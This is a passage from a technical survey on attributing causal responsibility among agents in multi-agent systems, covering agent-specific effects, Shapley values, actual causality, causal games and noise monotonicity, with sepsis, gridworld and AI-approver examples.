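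By the averages in the reward table, each cell accounts for a quarter of the lost points, or between 24.6% and 25.4% with a discount factor of 0.99. The scores do not reflect this even split, so someone who read them as losses would wrongly conclude that the first cell accounted for the largest share.

### Few decisive states in the sepsis runs

Triantafyllou and colleagues used the sepsis simulator to test whether the scores are spread evenly over a run or concentrated on a few states. From 600 failed runs, they took 8,728 alternative actions that each had a total counterfactual effect of at least 0.8. They kept the 437 actions that were taken between 4 and 10 rounds before the end and whose reverse state-specific effect was at least 0.1 in absolute value and had a variance of at least 0.01.

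For each action, Triantafyllou and colleagues computed the Gini coefficient of the state scores, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. It is zero if all states have the same score and approaches one if a single state among many has the entire score. In most runs, only a few states had sizeable scores, however many rounds lay between the action and the end. They conclude that one needs to infer only a few key states per run to estimate the reverse state-specific effect accurately.

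The selection of actions limits how far this result extends. The method needs some variance to divide the effect, but the threshold also removes actions whose effect through the environment was large and almost certain. An investigator may most want to know how the harm developed in those cases, and the scores would provide little information about them.

In the run with the switch to vasopressors at step 10, knowing the patient's counterfactual condition at step 13 would remove almost all uncertainty about the reverse state-specific effect. Knowing any earlier state would remove much less, so step 13 gets nearly all of the 0.446. The vasopressors may still have helped the patient before step 13. If they reliably raised the patient's blood pressure by step 11, for example, that step would get no credit for it, because a predictable improvement removes no uncertainty. The score for step 13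 could also include chance in the agents' choices, since the simulated clinician's overrides are partly random.

An investigator with limited time could still use the result to decide which part of the patient's course to reconstruct first. Better evidence about the patient's likely condition at step 13, such as data from similar patients who received vasopressors, would improve the precision of the 0.446 estimate more than the same evidence about step 11 or 12 would.

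## Dividing the agents' share, and agents who act only through others

In the sepsis run with the switch to vasopressors, the agents' part of the effect was 0.374, which includes the later responses of both the clinician and the AI. The clinician-specific and AI-specific effects need not add up to this joint effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues computed all three for the 8,728 actions they selected from 600 failed sepsis runs, and the sum of the separate effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

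The separate effects may not add up to the agents' combined effect, because each one holds the other agent to its recorded actions. Suppose the clinician overrode the AI in the recorded run, but would have accepted its new recommendations after a different first treatment. The benefit of those recommendations appears only if both agents respond to the change in treatment. The AI-specific effect leaves it out because the clinician's recorded overrides block the new recommendations. The clinician-specific effect leaves it out because the clinician accepts the AI's old recommendations instead.

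Agents' responses can also cancel out. The watchful clinician's effect is 0.082, for example, but the joint effect is zero when the AI can respond too. The AI-specific effect is also zero, because the clinician's recorded override makes the AI's second recommendation irrelevant.

### The Shapley value for two agents

To get scores that add up, Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value. We let the agents respond one after the other, credit each with the change in the effect when its responses come in, and average over the possible orders. For the clinician (cl) and the AI (ai), this gives

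$$\phi_{\mathrm{cl}} = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{ASE}^{\{\mathrm{cl}\}} + \tfrac12\left(\mathrm{ASE}^{\{\mathrm{cl},\mathrm{ai}\}} - \mathrm{ASE}^{\{\mathrm{ai}\}}\right),$$

and the AI's score follows by swapping the two. The watchful clinician's score is therefore ½ × 0.082 + ½ × (0 − 0) = 0.041, and the AI's is ½ × 0 + ½ × (0 − 0.082) = −0.041. The AI's score is negative because its changed recommendation removes the benefit of the clinician's changed response.

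The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the following four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to the joint effect. Invariance gives a score of zero to an agent that never changes the effect. Symmetry gives equal scores to agents that contribute equally. Contribution monotonicity requires that an agent's score depend only on its own marginal contributions and never fall when they rise.

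In the vasopressor run, the published percentages imply a score of about 0.217 for the AI's responses and 0.157 for the clinician's later responses. With two agents, the Shapley value splits the interaction equally between them, so their scores differ by the same amount as their separate effects. The AI-specific effect in this run must therefore have been about 0.06 larger than the clinician-specific effect.

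Across the 8,728 actions, the clinician's average share of the effect attributed to the agents fell to zero as trust in the AI became complete, leaving the AI with all of it.

### Why the planner scores zero

The gridworld result is harder to accept. After the forced pickup of the green object, the planner sent the second actor to the green location instead of the pink one. The Shapley value nevertheless assigned the agents' entire share to the second actor, and zero to the planner and the first actor.

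The first actor's zero is easy to explain, because it behaved the same way in both worlds. The planner did respond, but its instructions can affect the rewards only by changing what the actors do. In the mixed world, we insert every later action of every agent, including the actors' moves. The rule by which an actor would have followed an instruction is no longer in use, so it doesn't matter which instruction we insert. For every set $B$ of effect agents that leaves out the planner $P$,

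$$\mathrm{ASE}^{B\cup\{P\}} = \mathrm{ASE}^{B}.$$

If $B$ is empty, the planner gives its new instruction but the actor repeats its recorded moves, so the outcome doesn't change. If $B$ contains the actor, the actor makes its new moves whether or not the planner gives the instruction that prompted them. All of the planner's marginal contributions are therefore zero, and so is its score.

This argument doesn't depend on any numbers from the run, so a planner would score zero whether the actors did everything it said or ignored it. The same is true of any agent that can affect the environment only through other agents' actions.

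The sepsis AI can have a nonzero score only because Triantafyllou and colleagues model the clinician's acceptance as doing nothing, which lets the AI's choice affect the patient directly. If we described the clinician's action as ordering a treatment, the AI, like the planner, would score zero at every level of trust. We could also give the planner a nonzero score by describing the actor's behaviour as "follow the current instruction". The actor would then do the same thing in every world, and the agents' part of the effect would be attributed to the planner, provided that the actor takes the same route to the green location whatever it is carrying.

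### Who transmitted the effect and who steered it

The planner's zero share is correct as a measure of whose changed actions physically altered the rewards, since only the second actor moved differently. But it is a poor guide to what could have prevented the response. Without the planner's new instruction, the actor would probably have carried the green object to the pink location, where it earns nothing, so a developer would be wrong to conclude from the zero that the instruction didn't matter.

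As a rough estimate from the published rewards, if the actor had taken its recorded route to the pink location, the run would have lost the 180 points for the second delivery and earned at most 3.2 points, compared with 199 in the sampled run with the new instruction. Even if the second actor had avoided every coloured cell, the total would have been only about 103.

To measure steering directly, we can run the changed world twice with the same noise. In one run, the planner responds as it normally would. In the other, we pin its later instructions to their recorded values and let the actors respond by their own rules. With $a$ as the changed action and $P$ as the planner's later instructions, the effect of the planner's response is

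$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a} \mid \tau\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{a,\;P:=\tau(P)} \mid \tau\,].$$

Unlike the agent-specific effect, this comparison keeps the link from instruction to action. Triantafyllou and colleagues object to a path-specific effect that similarly fixes the AI's later recommendations, because it removes the clinician's dependence on the AI's policy. Here we want to know how much that dependence matters, so we compare outcomes with and without it.

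The example of the spare part shows what pinning can detect. Suppose a supervisor tells the mechanic to open the machine if the part is in stock and to patch it otherwise. One mechanic does only what the supervisor says. Another also opens the machine on seeing the part, whatever the supervisor says. The losses are the same as before, and negative numbers are reductions in the loss:

| Measure | Mechanic who waits for the instruction | Mechanic who also checks the stock |
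|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's agent-specific score | 0 | 0 |
| Mechanic's agent-specific score | −1 | −1 |
| Effect of the supervisor's new instruction, by pinning | −8 | 0 |
| Credit on the arrow from supervisor to mechanic | −4.5 | −1.67 |

The agent-specific scores are the same for both mechanics because we insert the mechanic's action regardless of what prompted it. Pinning the supervisor's instruction shows how the mechanics differ. If the supervisor still says "patch" when the part is in stock, the first mechanic patches the machine and the firm loses 8 instead of 0. The second mechanic opens it anyway, so the instruction makes no difference.

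If two supervisors gave the same instruction and either instruction would have been enough, pinning one at a time would show no effect for either supervisor. A recorded instruction can also make little sense in the changed world, as when the planner tells an actor with a green object to deliver it to the pink location. Part of the measured difference then comes from the harm of a bad instruction rather than the benefit of a good one.

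We could instead remove the instruction. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) does this when training two language-model agents, a Thinker and a Solver that sees the Thinker's output. The method has the Solver answer again without that output and credits the Thinker with the difference in reward. But it samples the second answer independently, so the difference in a single case can be due to chance. That matters less in training, which averages over many cases, than in an investigation of one run.

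*COSAC* (2026), another training method, gives each agent in a sequence credit for a direct effect and for an indirect effect through later agents who see its action. A planner would have no direct effect but could have a large indirect one, which would vanish if the actors ignored the planner. The two effects separate cleanly only if the team's reward is a sum of individual contributions. The spare part and the mechanic's work do not meet that condition because they are complements.

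### Crediting arrows instead of agents

The last row of the table comes from a different approach, which divides the effect among the arrows of the causal graph. In *Shapley Flow*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) developed one version to explain the predictions of machine-learning models. In their example, a model predicts whether a pavement is slippery, and the season matters only because it affects the rain and the use of a sprinkler. Methods that ignore these causal links leave the season without credit, much like the planner. Another method gives the season all the credit and the sprinkler none.

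Shapley Flow credits each arrow with the change in the outcome when we switch that arrow on, averaged over the orders in which changes could travel through the graph. The credit that enters an intermediate variable equals the credit that leaves it. If we cut the graph anywhere between the sources and the outcome, the credits on the arrows that cross the cut sum to the total effect.

*Flow-based Attribution in Graphical Models* (Singal, Michailidis and Ng, 2021) introduces the recursive Shapley value, which works from the top down. It first divides the effect among the sources, then divides the credit each variable receives among its outgoing arrows, according to how much credit the variable would lose if an arrow stopped transmitting the change. *Axiomatic effect propagation in structural causal models* (Singal and Michailidis, 2024) extends the method to models with noise and points out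 that it can also explain an individual case once we have inferred the noise.

With the first mechanic, the arrow from the part to the machine gets −5.5. The other −4.5 passes from the part to the supervisor, then to the mechanic, then to the machine, so each of the three arrows on this route gets −4.5. We shouldn't add the supervisor's −4.5 to the mechanic's, because they are the same contribution measured at two points on the route. The agent-specific score counts an effect only where it enters the environment, so it assigns the whole −4.5 to the mechanic. Counting the effect one step earlier would assign it to the supervisor instead.

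The second mechanic would open the machine either on the supervisor's instruction or on seeing the part, so the arrows to the mechanic from the supervisor and from the part share the credit, with −1.67 each. Pinning gave the supervisor zero here because the instruction was unnecessary. The supervisor's arrow still gets some credit because the instruction would have been enough without the mechanic's own check.

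Both methods require a known causal graph, and the credits depend on how much detail it includes. For example, adding the mechanic's own check to the graph changes the credit on the direct arrow from the part to the machine from −5.5 to −6.67, although the four possible losses are unchanged. In a long run with several agents, we would also have to add up the credits of many arrows to learn how much one agent influenced another.

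Arrow credits also can't distinguish making a decision from passing on information. In the gridworld, the planner relies on the reporter to learn what the actor has picked up, so the reporter would get as much credit as the planner for the new instruction, even though it only passes on a description. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a related criticism of both arrow-based methods, which let only the sources have a contribution of their own and so miss whatever an intermediate variable adds. The paper's alternative also intervenes on arrows but counts what intermediate variables add. The criticism is weaker when we study one changed action in a recorded run, because the noise is the same in both worlds and every difference between them begins with that action.

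For language-model agents, we can sometimes trace influence through the content of their messages. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) starts from the parts of the final output that earn points and uses a language model to trace each part back to the messages it drew on. It then divides the credit among the agents whose contributions were jointly sufficient. In one example, agent B supplies the key evidence, C rewrites it, and E produces the output directly from B's version. B and E each get half the credit, even though B produced none of the final output, and C gets nothing because its rewriting was unnecessary.

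In a medical question-answering test with three agents, this method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than computing Shapley values by rerunning every subset of agents, and it ranked the agents similarly (a rank correlation of 0.814). Jiang and colleagues don't claim there is a single correct way to trace the messages. They also found cases in which disrupting an agent that contributed little content did great damage, so tracing content can't replace a test of what would have happened without the agent.

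None of these measures shows whether the planner could have steered the actor elsewhere. To find out, we have to change the planner's instruction itself and compute the total counterfactual effect, as Triantafyllou and colleagues did in their second gridworld experiment. The decomposition again attributed the whole effect to the second actor's response, so only the total showed the planner's influence.

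## Holding other agents fixed, letting them respond, or letting them relearn

The total counterfactual effect of the planner's instruction assumes that the actors would have responded to a different instruction by the rules they already had. But people who ask what would have happened if an agent had acted differently may want to assume that the other agents repeat their recorded actions, or that they have learned new rules. The answers under these assumptions can differ by a factor of ten.

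In a hypothetical case, an AI approver screens requests and approves a harmful one, and harm follows. If the approver had refused, the request would have gone to a backup, which approves such requests with probability 0.9. Retraining the backup would lower this probability to 0.2. The outcome is 1 if the harm occurs and 0 otherwise.

| What the backup does after a refusal | Expected harm | Effect of refusing | Quantity |
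|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, as in the record | 0 | −1 | state-specific effect |
| Follows its current policy | 0.9 | −0.1 | total counterfactual effect |
| Follows its retrained policy | 0.2 | −0.8 | effect when policies can change |

The backup did nothing in the recorded run because the request never reached it. We therefore can't infer anything about the backup's noise from the record, and the −0.1 is an average over two possibilities. With probability 0.9, refusing would have changed nothing, and with probability 0.1, it would have prevented the harm.

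The −0.8 effect combines the approver's refusal with the backup's retraining. Retraining the backup would have made no difference on its own, since the approver approved the request before the backup could see it. Refusal alone has an effect of −0.1. The other −0.7 appears only if the approver refuses and the backup has been retrained.

### How the split can hide a backup

The theorem of Triantafyllou and colleagues attributes none of the −0.1 to the agents and all of it to the environment, because the harm still happens in the mixed world. This split suggests that the backup's response was irrelevant, although it would have cancelled nine tenths of the benefit of refusing.

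Counting the state first, the other of the two orders, makes the compensation visible:

$$\underbrace{-0.1 = 0 - 0.1}_{\text{agents first}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{-0.1 = -1 + 0.9}_{\text{state first}}$$

The refusal removes all of the harm, and the backup's response brings back 0.9 of it.

The agents' part is zero because one approval is enough to cause the harm, so a second adds nothing. If each approval caused separate harm, the backup's response would add 0.9 in the mixed world too, and both orders would give −1 and +0.9. Backups usually do the same job as the agent they replace, so the theorem's order is likely to hide the backups in the systems where an investigator needs to know about them.

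### Repeating the recorded actions

The −1 is useful when we want to know whether the approver's decision produced the harm, even if something else would have produced it anyway. Lawyers often start with the but-for test, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. This test fails when there is a backup cause. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the but-for test, yet we still want to call it the cause.

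Halpern's solution is to pin some variables at the values they actually had. Suppose that $X = x$ and the outcome $\varphi$ both occurred. Then $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if there are an alternative value $x'$ and a set of other variables $W$, with actual values $w$, such that

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; W \leftarrow w]\;\neg\varphi,$$

which means that $\varphi$ would not have occurred with $X$ changed and $W$ pinned. If $X$ contains several variables, no smaller part of it may pass the same test. In the example, $W$ is whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. It didn't, so we pin it at "no" and take away Suzy's throw, and the bottle survives. Nothing we could pin would do the same for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does.

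Earlier versions of the definition also allowed contingencies that never happened, such as Billy not throwing, and needed a further condition to keep Billy's throw from counting as a cause. Halpern allows only actual values, which makes the definition simpler and lets it handle several examples that caused problems for the earlier versions.

For the approver, we hold the backup's inaction fixed and change the approver's decision to a refusal. The harm disappears, so approving the request was an actual cause, even if the backup would certainly have approved it otherwise. The state-specific effect uses the same comparison, but it holds every later action fixed and measures the size of the change. Halpern's test gives only a yes or no, based on whether holding some set of variables fixed reveals a dependence, and that set can include variables that describe the state.

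Pinning works badly when the pinned action was a reaction to the one we change. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then poisons the coffee, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives. If we pin the poison and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of survival under the definition, even though the assassin would not have poisoned the coffee without it. Halpern handles this case by excluding worlds that are too abnormal, such as one with poison and no antidote.

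Adding normality to the definition doesn't always help. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, change the story so that the bodyguard must put the antidote in either the victim's water or the wine. The assassin watches, then poisons the other drink. The bodyguard protects the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, moving the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, since the assassin would have switched to the water. The state-specific effect of the bodyguard's choice would be just as misleading, while the total counterfactual effect is zero. Adding normality overcorrects, because nothing then counts as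 a cause, including the poisoning.

Their own definition depends on what each agent knew. It starts from a minimal set of actions we would have to dictate to prevent the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the changed world. The other actions in the set are contingencies, which we may set but don't blame. Dictating the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so no minimal set includes the bodyguard's. If the backup would have passed a request that the approver refused, we have to dictate both the approver's refusal and the backup's inaction. The backup would have had new information, because the request had been refused, so its inaction is a contingency and the approver's decision is the cause.

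The definitions also give different results in Goofspiel, a card game that Triantafyllou and colleagues simulated with 12 actions per game. In most games, Halpern's definition counted at least two actions as parts of causes even though the agents would have had different information when they took them. Correcting for this and for non-minimal contingencies changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112% depending on how responsibility was calculated.

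A related problem arises when an agent is its own backup. Suppose an assassin poisons the water early and would have poisoned it later if the first chance had passed. A widely used measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern divides responsibility by the total number of actions in the cause and the contingency, so this assassin's degree of responsibility is ½, compared with 1 for an assassin without a backup plan. Triantafyllou and colleagues leave out the agent's own contingencies, which restores the degree to 1. Under their definition, when the backup would have passed the request, the approver's degree is ½ if we model the two as separate agents and 1 if we treat them as a single screening system.

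### Pinned actions in training

Reinforcement learning uses a similar comparison for a different purpose. When a team of agents shares one reward, each agent needs to learn whether its own action helped. The other agents are also trying things out, which makes the shared reward a noisy guide. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, address this with a method called COMA, which compares the value of the agents' joint action with a counterfactual baseline:

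$$A_i(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid o_i)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-i},a_i')\big).$$

Here $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the expected total reward if the agents take joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and then follow their current policies. The baseline holds the other agents' actions, $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$, fixed and averages over the actions agent $i$ might have taken given what it has observed, $o_i$. If $A_i$ is positive, agent $i$'s action was better than its average in that situation, given the same actions by its teammates, and training makes that action more likely.

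An older method, difference rewards, replaces the agent's action with a default one. This typically requires extra simulations, and it's often unclear what the default should be. COMA needs neither extra simulations nor a default action, because a neural network learns to estimate $Q$ during training. Subtracting the baseline doesn't bias learning, since the baseline doesn't depend on which action the agent chose. Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft, where each unit was an agent with a limited view. It performed significantly better on average than the other methods of its type that they tried.

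COMA holds the other agents' actions fixed only for the current step. $Q$ includes their later responses, so it includes the backup's response if the backup acts after the approver. Suppose harm gives a reward of −1 and the approver currently passes half of such requests. $Q$ is −1 for passing and −0.9 for refusing, so the baseline is −0.95 and the advantage of passing is −0.05.

Suppose the approver and the backup vote at the same time, and one vote in favor is enough to pass the request. If the backup voted against it, the approver's vote to pass gets an advantage of −0.5. If the backup voted for it, the advantage is 0, because the approver's vote made no difference. The backup votes to pass 90% of the time, so the average is again −0.05. Pinning does little harm in training because the agent learns from many samples, and the other agents' actions vary across them.

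### Responding under existing policies

To find out whether a refusal would have prevented the harm, we have to let the backup respond, as we do when computing the total counterfactual effect. An agent that remembers earlier rounds can behave differently after a refusal under the same policy, provided the recorded state includes its memory.

*MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025), a tool for explaining the behaviour of multi-agent systems, also lets the other agents respond. It fits a causal model to logs of the system, replaces one agent's entire sequence of actions with draws from a baseline policy, and uses the model to simulate how the other agents and the environment would react. The agent's score is the recorded outcome minus the average simulated outcome. The other agents respond only through the rules in the fitted model, so they don't relearn, although Weinberg describes them as adapting.

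Unlike a total counterfactual effect, the score covers everything the agent did rather than one action, has the opposite sign, and depends on the baseline policy. If the baseline always refuses, the approver's score is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, but if the baseline passes half of all requests, the score is 0.05. The procedure also differs in simulating new runs without first inferring the noise in the recorded one, so luck in that run affects the score. If the approver never refused a request in the logs, the fitted model has no examples of what the backup does after a refusal, so the 0.9 would be a guess.

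MACIE can also compute Shapley values, but these hold agents outside the coalition to the baseline policy instead of their own. If the baseline for both agents is to refuse, the expected harm is 0 when neither uses its own policy, 1 when only the approver does, 0.9 when only the backup does, and 1 when both do. The approver's share of the harm is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55, and the backup's is 0.45, even though the backup did nothing in the run.

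Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, make a different assumption about the agents outside the coalition. They keep the coalition's strategies and let everyone else choose whichever strategies make the bad outcome least likely. For a coalition $A$ and a bad outcome $\varphi$, the value is

$$v(A) = \min_{\sigma_{-A}} P(\varphi \mid \sigma_A, \sigma_{-A}),$$

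where $\sigma_A$ are the coalition's actual strategies and $\sigma_{-A}$ those of the others. The Shapley value then divides responsibility among the agents.

In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in the snow, and neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. They crash only if neither stops.

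| Who keeps the strategy of not braking | Lowest possible probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| both cars | 1 |
| first car only | 0.6 |
| second car only | 0.2 |
| neither | 0.12 |

If the second car still didn't brake, the first car's braking would have reduced the probability of a crash by 0.8. If the second car had braked too, the first car's braking would have reduced the probability from 0.6 to 0.12, a reduction of 0.48. The first car's responsibility is the average of these two reductions, 0.64. The second car's is 0.24, the average of 0.4 and 0.08. The first car's responsibility is greater because it was more likely to be able to stop.

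Half of each score therefore comes from a world in which the other car also behaves as well as possible, which is neither what it did nor what its policy would have made it do. Mu and Najib justify this on the grounds that responsibility depends on what agents could have done to prevent the outcome. For the approver and the backup, their method also gives 0.55 and 0.45, because refusing is the best way to avoid the harm. These numbers are suited to judging which agents have dangerous policies, but the 0.45 is not an effect of anything the backup did. The method also scores strategies before the outcome of a run is known, so it doesn't use the record of a particular crash.

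### Choosing new policies

In the last part of their paper, Mu and Najib let agents choose strategies based on both their rewards and their responsibility. When agents choose their own policies, a change to one agent's policy can change the others' too. Hammond, Fox and colleagues represent this with causal games in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). These games have a variable for each agent's decision rule, in addition to the usual variables for actions and events. Arrows run to each decision-rule variable from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing that rule.

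A post-policy intervention changes something after the agents have chosen their policies. They can still react to what they see, but only by following those policies, as the backup does in the −0.1 case. A pre-policy intervention changes the game before they choose, and they know about the change. We therefore work out the agents' policies before making a post-policy change, but after making a pre-policy one. Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference lies in what the agents know when they choose their policies, not in the order in which they act.

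The main example is a worker who decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. Half of workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and university costs 1 for a hard worker and 2 for a lazy one. The firm wants hard workers but sees only whether an applicant has a degree. Given its payoffs, it should hire any applicant with more than a one-in-three chance of being hard-working.

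Suppose every worker has to go to university. If the firm knows this in advance, it learns nothing from a degree, so it hires everyone, and the average worker gets 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the firm doesn't know, the result depends on the hiring rule it already has. In one equilibrium nobody goes to university, so the firm never meets a graduate and could have any rule for hiring them. If it rejects them all, the average worker gets −1.5. Hammond and colleagues give −1.5 and 3.5 as the possible answers, but the firm could also hire graduates with any probability between 0 and 1, so every value from −1.5 to 3.5 is possible.

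### When there is no single effect

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own policy. A game can have several, and the assumption that agents are rational doesn't tell us which one they will play. The hiring game has three kinds. Now suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university at random, and the firm knows it. A degree again carries no information, so the firm hires everyone and the average worker gets 5 − 0.75 = 4.25. This number is the same whatever the firm and the workers did before, but subtracting the earlier payoffs gives three different effects:

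| Equilibrium before the lottery | Worker's payoff before | Effect of the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody goes to university | 5 | −0.75 |
| Half of the hard workers go, and no lazy ones | 4 | +0.25 |
| Everybody goes | 3.5 | +0.75 |

The lottery helps workers in two of the equilibria and hurts them in the third, so we can't tell even the sign of its effect without knowing which equilibrium they were in.

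The equilibrium after a change can be uncertain too. Suppose a company makes the approver refuse all requests of the harmful kind and sends them to two backups, which can stop a request only if both examine it carefully. Careful examination lowers a backup's payoff by 1, and the harm lowers each backup's payoff by 3. Each backup does best to match the other's level of care, so it is an equilibrium for both to be careful and also for both to be careless. The effect of the new rule on harm is −1 in the first equilibrium and 0 in the second. In a third equilibrium, each backup is careful a third of the time, and the effect is about −0.11.

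Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a causal question as a set, with one element for each equilibrium. We can report the highest and lowest values or ask whether a claim holds in every equilibrium. We can also assign probabilities to the equilibria, but then the result depends on those probabilities. If we know how the agents learn, it may be better to run the learning process and measure the policies it produces, as the company did to get the backup's 0.2.

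Counterfactuals about a recorded run are also difficult because the record may provide little evidence of what an agent would have done under a different policy. Suppose the approver refused a different request, and so did the backup under its old policy. If the same noise term drives both of the backup's policies, with the old one passing a request when the noise is at most 0.9 and the new one when it is at most 0.2, the noise must have been above 0.9, so the retrained backup would also have refused. Hammond and colleagues instead assume that an agent's random choices under one policy are independent of its choices under another. The retrained backup would then have passed the request with probability 0.2, despite the recorded refusal.

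They also have to decide which policies to carry over from the record. In most of their paper they recompute every policy, which is simple but discards what the record shows about agents whose policies the change could not have affected. Their alternative keeps as many recorded policies as possible.

### Explaining an event or changing a rule

For a single past event, the other agents should respond under the policies they had at the time, so the relevant effect is −0.1. Using the −0.8 would greatly overstate what a refusal could have achieved, because the backup was retrained only later. Replaying a run of language-model agents with unchanged models is meant to estimate the same kind of effect as the −0.1. The report should also give the −1, because the two effects together show that the harm came about through the approver's decision and that the backup would probably have kept a refusal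 from helping. If the report gave only the −0.1, the company might conclude that the approver works well enough.

A company considering a new rule should ask what the other agents will do after they adapt to it. If it plans to make the approver refuse such requests and to retrain the backup, −0.8 is the better forecast of the effect for each request like this one. Until the retraining finishes, the effect is still −0.1. Adaptation can also make the rule less effective, for example if people who send harmful requests learn to reword them.

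Often only some of the agents know about a change. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend the framework to this case by letting each agent choose its policy in response to only the interventions it can see. They use it to study taxes and rewards that change agents' incentives, and situations in which one agent gains an advantage by committing to a policy before the others choose theirs. In the approver example, suppose half of the refused requests go to the retrained backup and half to another team's backup, which nobody has told about the new rule and still passes 90% of them. The expected harm is then 0.55, and the new rule's effect is −0.45.

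## The assumptions that make these effects computable

We could compute every effect so far because the examples came with equations. For example, the patient who died after two rounds of C would have survived with probability 0.543, but that figure depends on a single noise term determining whether each treatment worked. Real records contain frequencies instead of equations, and many sets of equations fit the same frequencies.

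Suppose treatment C harms 60% of patients and treatment E harms 30%. If C harmed a particular patient, how likely is it that E would have harmed the same patient?

### What a trial cannot measure

There are four kinds of patient. If $q$ is the share whom both treatments would harm, the two harm rates determine the other shares:

| Kind of patient | Share |
|---|---|
| Both treatments would harm them | $q$ |
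| Only C would | $0.6 - q$ |
| Only E would | $0.3 - q$ |
| Neither would | $0.1 + q$ |

No share can be negative, so $q$ lies between 0 and 0.3. The probability that E would have harmed our patient is $q/0.6$, which can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. A larger trial doesn't narrow this range, because each patient receives only one treatment, so we never observe which kind they are.

| Assumption | $q$ | Probability that E would have harmed this patient | Total effect of E on harm |
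|---|---|---|---|
| No patient is vulnerable to both | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Outcomes under C and E are independent | 0.18 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Noise monotonicity | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In all three models, switching everyone from C to E would lower the harm rate by 0.3, but the models differ in who would benefit. If $q$ is zero, E would spare every patient whom C harms, but it would harm three quarters of those whom C spares. If $q$ is 0.3, E would spare half of the patients whom C harms and would harm none of those whom C spares.

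### Agent-specific effects depend on the same unknown

Averaging over patients removes $q$ from the total effect but not from an agent-specific effect. Suppose the 60% and 30% are now the rates at which patients become unstable after C and E. A nurse gives a rescue drug to every unstable patient and to nobody else. An unstable patient dies without the drug and survives with it, so no one dies under either treatment, and the total effect of E on deaths is zero.

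To find the nurse-specific effect of E, we give everyone C but have the nurse take the action that would have followed E. The nurse then withholds the drug from patients who are unstable after C but would have been stable after E, and these are the patients who die. Their share is $0.6 - q$, so the effect on deaths is 0.3 under noise monotonicity, 0.42 if the patient's conditions after C and E are independent, and anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 if we assume neither.

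Triantafyllou and colleagues proved in 2024 that this problem is general. Even the forward-looking version of an agent-specific effect, which doesn't condition on a recorded run, is not identifiable if the outcome comes more than one step after the action. With simultaneous moves, an outcome one step after the action comes too early for anyone's response to affect it, so the effect is zero. When the outcome comes two steps after the action, the state just after the action is a recanting witness, and the proof uses the criterion of Avin and colleagues. The result holds even if we can run experiments as well as observe.

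For a recorded run, we also have to reconcile the evidence that one action occurred with the assumption that a different one did. The total effect then depends on $q$ too, as it does for the patient whom C harmed.

### Noise monotonicity

To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume noise monotonicity, which means that raising a variable's noise term never lowers the variable in a chosen ordering of its values. We can think of a patient's noise as frailty. If we rank harm above no harm, a frailer patient does no better than a sturdier one under the same treatment. Each treatment then has a frailty threshold above which it causes harm. Treatment C harms the frailest 60% and treatment E the frailest 30%, so C also harms everyone E harms.

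The general formula is a lemma in the 2024 paper. Let $x^1, \dots, x^k$ be values of a variable $X$, and let $pa^1, \dots, pa^k$ be settings of its direct causes. The probability that $X$ would take value $x^i$ under setting $pa^i$, for every $i$ at once, is

$$P\Big(\bigwedge_i x^i_{pa^i}\Big) = \max\Big(0,\; \min_i P(X \le x^i \mid pa^i) - \max_i P(X < x^i \mid pa^i)\Big).$$

Under each setting $pa^i$, the noise values that produce $x^i$ form an interval, which runs from $P(X < x^i \mid pa^i)$ to $P(X \le x^i \mid pa^i)$ if we measure the noise by its cumulative probability. All the values occur together when the noise falls in every interval. The formula subtracts the highest lower end from the lowest upper end, and returns zero if the intervals don't overlap.

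For harm under both treatments, both upper ends are 1, and the lower ends are 0.4 for C and 0.7 for E, so the joint probability is $1 - 0.7 = 0.3$. Dividing by the 0.6 probability of harm under C gives 0.5. The formula gives a probability of $\max(0,\, 0.4 - 0.7) = 0$ that only E would harm a patient.

The lemma is enough to compute a whole agent-specific effect. Because different variables have independent noise terms, we can write any counterfactual probability in the model as a sum of products, with one factor per variable. The lemma lets us compute each factor from ordinary conditional frequencies. The same calculation works for more than two worlds, including the three that agent-specific effects require.

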